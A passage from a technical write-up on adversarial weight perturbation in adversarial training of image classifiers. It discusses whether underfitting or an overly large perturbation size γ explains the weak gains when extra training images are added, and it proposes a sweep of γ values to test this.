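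Underfitting is a more plausible explanation with millions of generated images, where accuracy kept rising as Wang and colleagues trained for longer. CutMix fits the same pattern, since it helped only the larger network when used with external images. If underfitting is the cause, AWP should be most useful on a large network near the end of a long run, and least useful on a small network in a short run.

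### Was γ too large?

Both RST comparisons reused the γ that had worked on 50,000 images, which may be too large once added data has removed most of the overfitting.

The ResNet-18 runs weakly suggest that the best γ depends on how much overfitting remains. γ = 0.01 gave the best robust accuracy at the end of training, when overfitting is worst, but γ = 0.005 did better with early stopping. These differences are only 0.7 and 0.3 points on 1,000 images, so they could be chance. Clean accuracy at the end of training changed more, from 78.6% at γ = 0.01 to 81.3% at γ = 0.001, which suggests that a smaller perturbation could recover some of the clean accuracy that RST loses with AWP.

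A weaker perturbation might not improve robust accuracy. With early stopping, γ = 0.001 gave the same 45.4% as plain adversarial training and didn't flatten the loss on either measure. If RST behaves the same way, the useful range would be narrow, between a perturbation too weak to help and one that lowers clean accuracy too much.

A direct test would be to train the same RST network with γ at 0, 0.001, 0.0025 and 0.005. If robust accuracy peaked at one of the two middle values, the old setting would have been too strong. If robust and training accuracy both fell steadily as γ increased from 0, underfitting would be the better explanation. If neither changed much, AWP would have had little left to flatten.

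Kim and colleagues have released their trained networks, so part of the work may need no new training. Anyone could compare pairs of networks that differ only in AWP, both with and without external images, and check whether the gain depends on architecture or on how flat the loss was before AWP. The networks trained with AWP all used γ = 0.005, so testing whether a smaller value helps would still take new runs.
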